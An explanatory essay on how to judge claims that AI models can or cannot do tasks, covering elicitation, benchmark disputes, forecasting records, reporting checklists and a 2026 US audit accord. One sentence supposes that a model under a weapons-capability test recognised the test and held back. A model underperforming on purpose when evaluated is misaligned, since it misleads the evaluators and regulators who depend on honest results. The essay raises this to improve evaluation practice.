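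Two prompts that fail on the same questions are better evidence than one prompt that fails twice. A short calculation shows how much better. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability and that, if it does, a good prompt will bring out a success in 20% of attempts. Twenty failures in a row would then have a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. After seeing them, the tester should lower the 50% to:

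0.012 / (0.012 + 1) ≈ 1%

But the prompt may be a bad one. If there is a 30% chance that it never elicits the ability, a capable model will fail all twenty attempts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.012, or about 31%. The tester's estimate then falls only to 24%, and even a million more attempts with the same prompt would not lower it below 23%. Twenty attempts with each of three prompts would lower the estimate to about 3% if the prompts fail independently. That assumption is optimistic, since prompts written by one person tend to share the same flaws.

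Repeated failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence is stronger when testers vary how they try to elicit the ability than when they repeat the same test. An honest report that a model cannot do something also describes what the testers tried, as in "we tried three prompts, with and without tools, and it never succeeded". The same standard applies to a developer who says that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon. A mistake there would be far more dangerous, and the model may have recognised the test and held back.

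### What people infer from a few answers

Readers who see a screenshot of a model succeeding or failing at one task usually draw conclusions about other tasks too. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who have seen a model get something right or wrong form beliefs about where else it will succeed, which they call the human generalization function. They collected about 19,000 examples of these inferences across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, two large collections of test questions. The inferences were consistent enough for language-processing software to predict them.

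They then compared people's expectations with the models' performance. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

For example, suppose a shop has 1,000 requests and lets a model answer those its staff expect it to get right. Each correct answer saves £1. A weaker model makes mistakes where staff expect them, so they don't give it most of those requests. A stronger model impresses them, and they let it answer nearly every request.

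| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests staff give it | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 81 |
| Net result if a mistake costs £1 | +£480 | +£738 |
| Net result if a mistake costs £20 | +£290 | −£801 |

The stronger model is the better choice when mistakes do little harm, but a very bad one when they do serious harm, because staff trust it on tasks it gets wrong. This trust probably arises because people judge models as they judge each other. They expect a model that can do advanced algebra to be able to add up a bill, as a person nearly always can.

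The models in the study are now old, so its results can't show how large the effect is today. But the mismatch hasn't disappeared, since even the best models on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam were unreliable on some questions that people find easy. Readers can therefore trust a model too much to handle refunds after seeing it write a brilliant proof, or doubt its proofs too much after seeing it make an absurd mistake about a picture.

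### *The Illusion of Thinking*

A public dispute in June 2025 concerned the difference between failing at a task and being unable to do it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) at Apple compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. They tested the models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river.

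Shojaee and colleagues found three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. They concluded that reasoning delays the collapse but that both kinds of model have the same fundamental limits. Many people who shared the paper went further and took it as proof that AI can't reason.

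*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that soon followed, argues that the tests measured other things besides reasoning. Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Some of the puzzles were impossible. For example, under the puzzle's rules, a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across. A program that checks only for a valid list of moves will mark every answer to such a puzzle as a failure, including a correct statement that there is no solution.

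Another objection in the reply is that the models had to write out every move. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table is based on an assumed ten tokens per move and a 99.9% chance that a model gets each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
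| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for 15 disks, however well it understands the puzzle. In the last column, accuracy also drops to almost nothing even though the model is as good at each move as before, so a collapse on a graph doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning has broken down. The reply recommends checking that puzzles are solvable, measuring difficulty by the computation required rather than the length of the answer, and accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that generates the moves.

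These objections are strong against the broad conclusion, but they don't explain every failure. Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they left out the impossible river crossings, the models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, which fits easily within the output limit, so the models were making real mistakes.

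In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system built on the small model GPT-4.1 mini had solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their harness supplied the strategy, prompted the model for one move at a time and used votes among repeated answers to catch errors. Since the model didn't have to find the strategy, the result isn't evidence that it could have planned the solution. The result does refute the claim that systems built on language models can't carry out such long procedures.

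The Apple experiment found that several reasoning models of early 2025 became unreliable as the puzzles grew, and never solved the largest, when they had to write out the whole solution in a single answer. This finding is narrower than the claim that spread. It was useful to anyone who planned to use those models in that way, but it didn't settle whether they could reason.

### How long a "cannot" stays true

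Even a well-supported claim of inability applies only to the models of its time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test of real paid freelance projects, which measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort.

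A journalist could correctly write in October 2025 that AI agents could hardly ever complete such projects to a professional standard, but that claim was wrong thirteen months later. The new score doesn't justify reporting that agents usually succeed, because Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly 59% of the projects. The score also doesn't apply to AI in general. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each score about 21%, so a company that tried either of those would have seen about half the success rate.

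The index has 240 projects, so each of these scores has a standard error of about three percentage points, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 20 points. Before concluding that Fable 5.2 is better at freelance work, a reader still needs to know whether all three models had comparable tools and effort, especially because the company that published the comparison sells Fable 5.2.

Claims that models won't be able to do something soon have a worse record than claims about the present. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. In March 2025, Todd himself expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely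 hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Leaders of AI companies were the main group to err in the other direction, though only slightly. Todd reckons that someone who heard them promise a result in six months and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done well. That is good advice for a journalist, but a buyer who needs the feature in six months might still have to wait up to a year longer.

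Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low for the cybersecurity test Cybench. By the same figures, models had passed Todd's 32% a year early. Forecasters could evidently do well one year ahead on some benchmarks, but it was hard to know beforehand which ones. A claim that models can't do something should therefore be dated, and it shouldn't promise how long the inability will last.

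### What a published result should include

McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They wrote it because reports on these tests often give outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality. Developers can use its 28 criteria, grouped in six categories, as a checklist, and readers can use them to assess a report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three developers' reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard was. The paper notes that several developers already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

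Audit Cards, a 2025 proposal by Staufer and colleagues, focuses on the circumstances of a test: who the auditors are, what they examined, what access they had, what protected the process from interference and who reviewed the work.

Neither proposal was written for a newspaper article or a post about refunds, but a short version of both fits on an index card.

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
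|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The exact model name, and whether it is an alias | Readers test a different model |
| Date | When the attempts took place | An old result passes for a current one |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and output limit | A cut-off answer looks like a lack of skill |
| Harness | App or API, system prompt and tools | A failure of the shop's software counts against the model |
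| Tasks | Where they came from and how the tester chose them | Readers take a set of hard cases for ordinary use |
| Attempts | How many tasks, how many tries at each, and how many results went unreported | One lucky or unlucky draw becomes a headline |
| Interval | The range of true rates that fit the result | Noise looks like a difference |
| Elicitation | Which other prompts and tools the tester tried | "We didn't manage it" becomes "it can't" |
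| Funding | Who paid, and who had a say over publication | Readers can't allow for a conflict of interest |

Filling in the list doesn't replace checking the answers. A tester can complete all nine rows and still use a faulty answer key, so a good report also explains who or what marked the answers.

A claim that a model can do a task needs little more than the prompt, the full answer and proof that the answer is right. For a claim that a model cannot do a task, the row on elicitation matters most, and viral posts almost always omit that information.

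### Rewriting a viral claim

The customer's caption, "AI can't even do a refund", meets none of the nine requirements. The customer can't fix this alone, because only the shop knows the model and the harness. Suppose the shop investigates and publishes the following, with invented results for an invented model:

> On 3 and 4 December 2026, we tested our website's assistant, which uses the snapshot `model-x-2026-10-01` through the provider's API at medium reasoning effort and the default temperature. It could look up orders and issue refunds. We drew 400 different refund requests at random from last month's messages, 200 that mentioned a second price for the same product and 200 that did not, and tried each once. Staff checked every refund against the order. The assistant refunded the wrong amount in 58 of the 200 requests with a second price (29%, 95% interval 23% to 36%) and in 6 of the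 200 others (3%, interval 1% to 6%). We then told it to use only the price in the order record. On 200 new requests with a second price, it made 4 mistakes (2%, interval 1% to 5%). We tried no other instructions. We paid for the test ourselves, and we report every attempt.

This version contradicts the caption, since the assistant got most refunds right even before the change. It also shows that the customer had found a serious problem, because more than a quarter of customers who mentioned a second price got the wrong refund. One extra instruction removed most of the errors. The shop tested that instruction on new, separately drawn requests rather than on the messages it had used to choose it.

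Most people won't read two paragraphs under a screenshot, but a headline can still be accurate. "Shop's AI assistant got 29% of refunds wrong when customers mentioned a second price" is only a little longer than the original headline, and it names a system, a task and a rate, whereas the original refers to all of AI.

### What journalists, buyers and regulators need

A journalist mostly has to work out which of the four claims a source is making and whether the source has the right kind of evidence for it. Before reporting that a model can't do something, the journalist can take a few minutes to run the same prompt ten times and then try two better ones. If any of the answers is right, the story is about reliability. If none is, the journalist can report what happened and when, and ask the provider whether a setting explains it.

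Buyers need a failure rate for their own requests, which no public score provides. They may also rely on an outside assessment of a provider's safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, advises them to ask who did the assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. She warns that customers can mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. Her company sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but her advice is sound. An assessment also needs a date, because the provider may have changed the system since. Desai mentions a new certification scheme that retests AI agents every quarter. That would catch lasting changes but could miss brief ones, such as the three Claude bugs of 2025, which all lasted less than a quarter.

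Regulators more often have to judge claims that something will not happen, such as a model helping with an attack. These claims are the hardest to support, and the evidence usually comes from the company that wants to release the model. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed that September, sets out when testing by outside evaluators working inside a company is credible. The evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and keep full control over what they write. Their pay mustn't depend on their findings, and unflattering findings shouldn't put their funding at risk. They should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors and be able to publish their methods and results after a time-limited check for sensitive material.

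These conditions deal with weak elicitation as well as bias. An evaluator with only the public API can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, but one with staff-level access can switch the filter off and test again.

### What the US commitments require

Eleven days after that letter, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The document has fewer than 400 words. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

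The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
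| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Stan points out that no date applies to the auditors' work, so hiring an auditor does not guarantee a completed audit. Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The four layers don't specify the tests, the number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, with no stated duty to show them to anyone else.

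The audits also cover less than "model safety" may suggest. The controls address risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from getting into other people's systems, which is a sensible priority after the incidents of 2026. But an auditor could approve every control at a company whose model gets a third of refunds wrong, so a provider that advertised its audit as evidence of accuracy would be misusing it.

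The commitments are voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing them. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) quotes the French lawyer Eric Barbry, who asks who would punish a company that broke them. But Barbry also thinks companies can't simply ignore such promises, especially while calls for regulation are growing. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. A week before it was signed, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models.

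The deadlines still give outsiders something definite to check. In January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, what other business the auditor has with the company, what questions the auditor will examine and what access it will have. The accord doesn't require the companies to answer. But if one of them cites its auditor as proof that a model is safe, readers need those answers, along with the snapshot and the date, to judge the claim.
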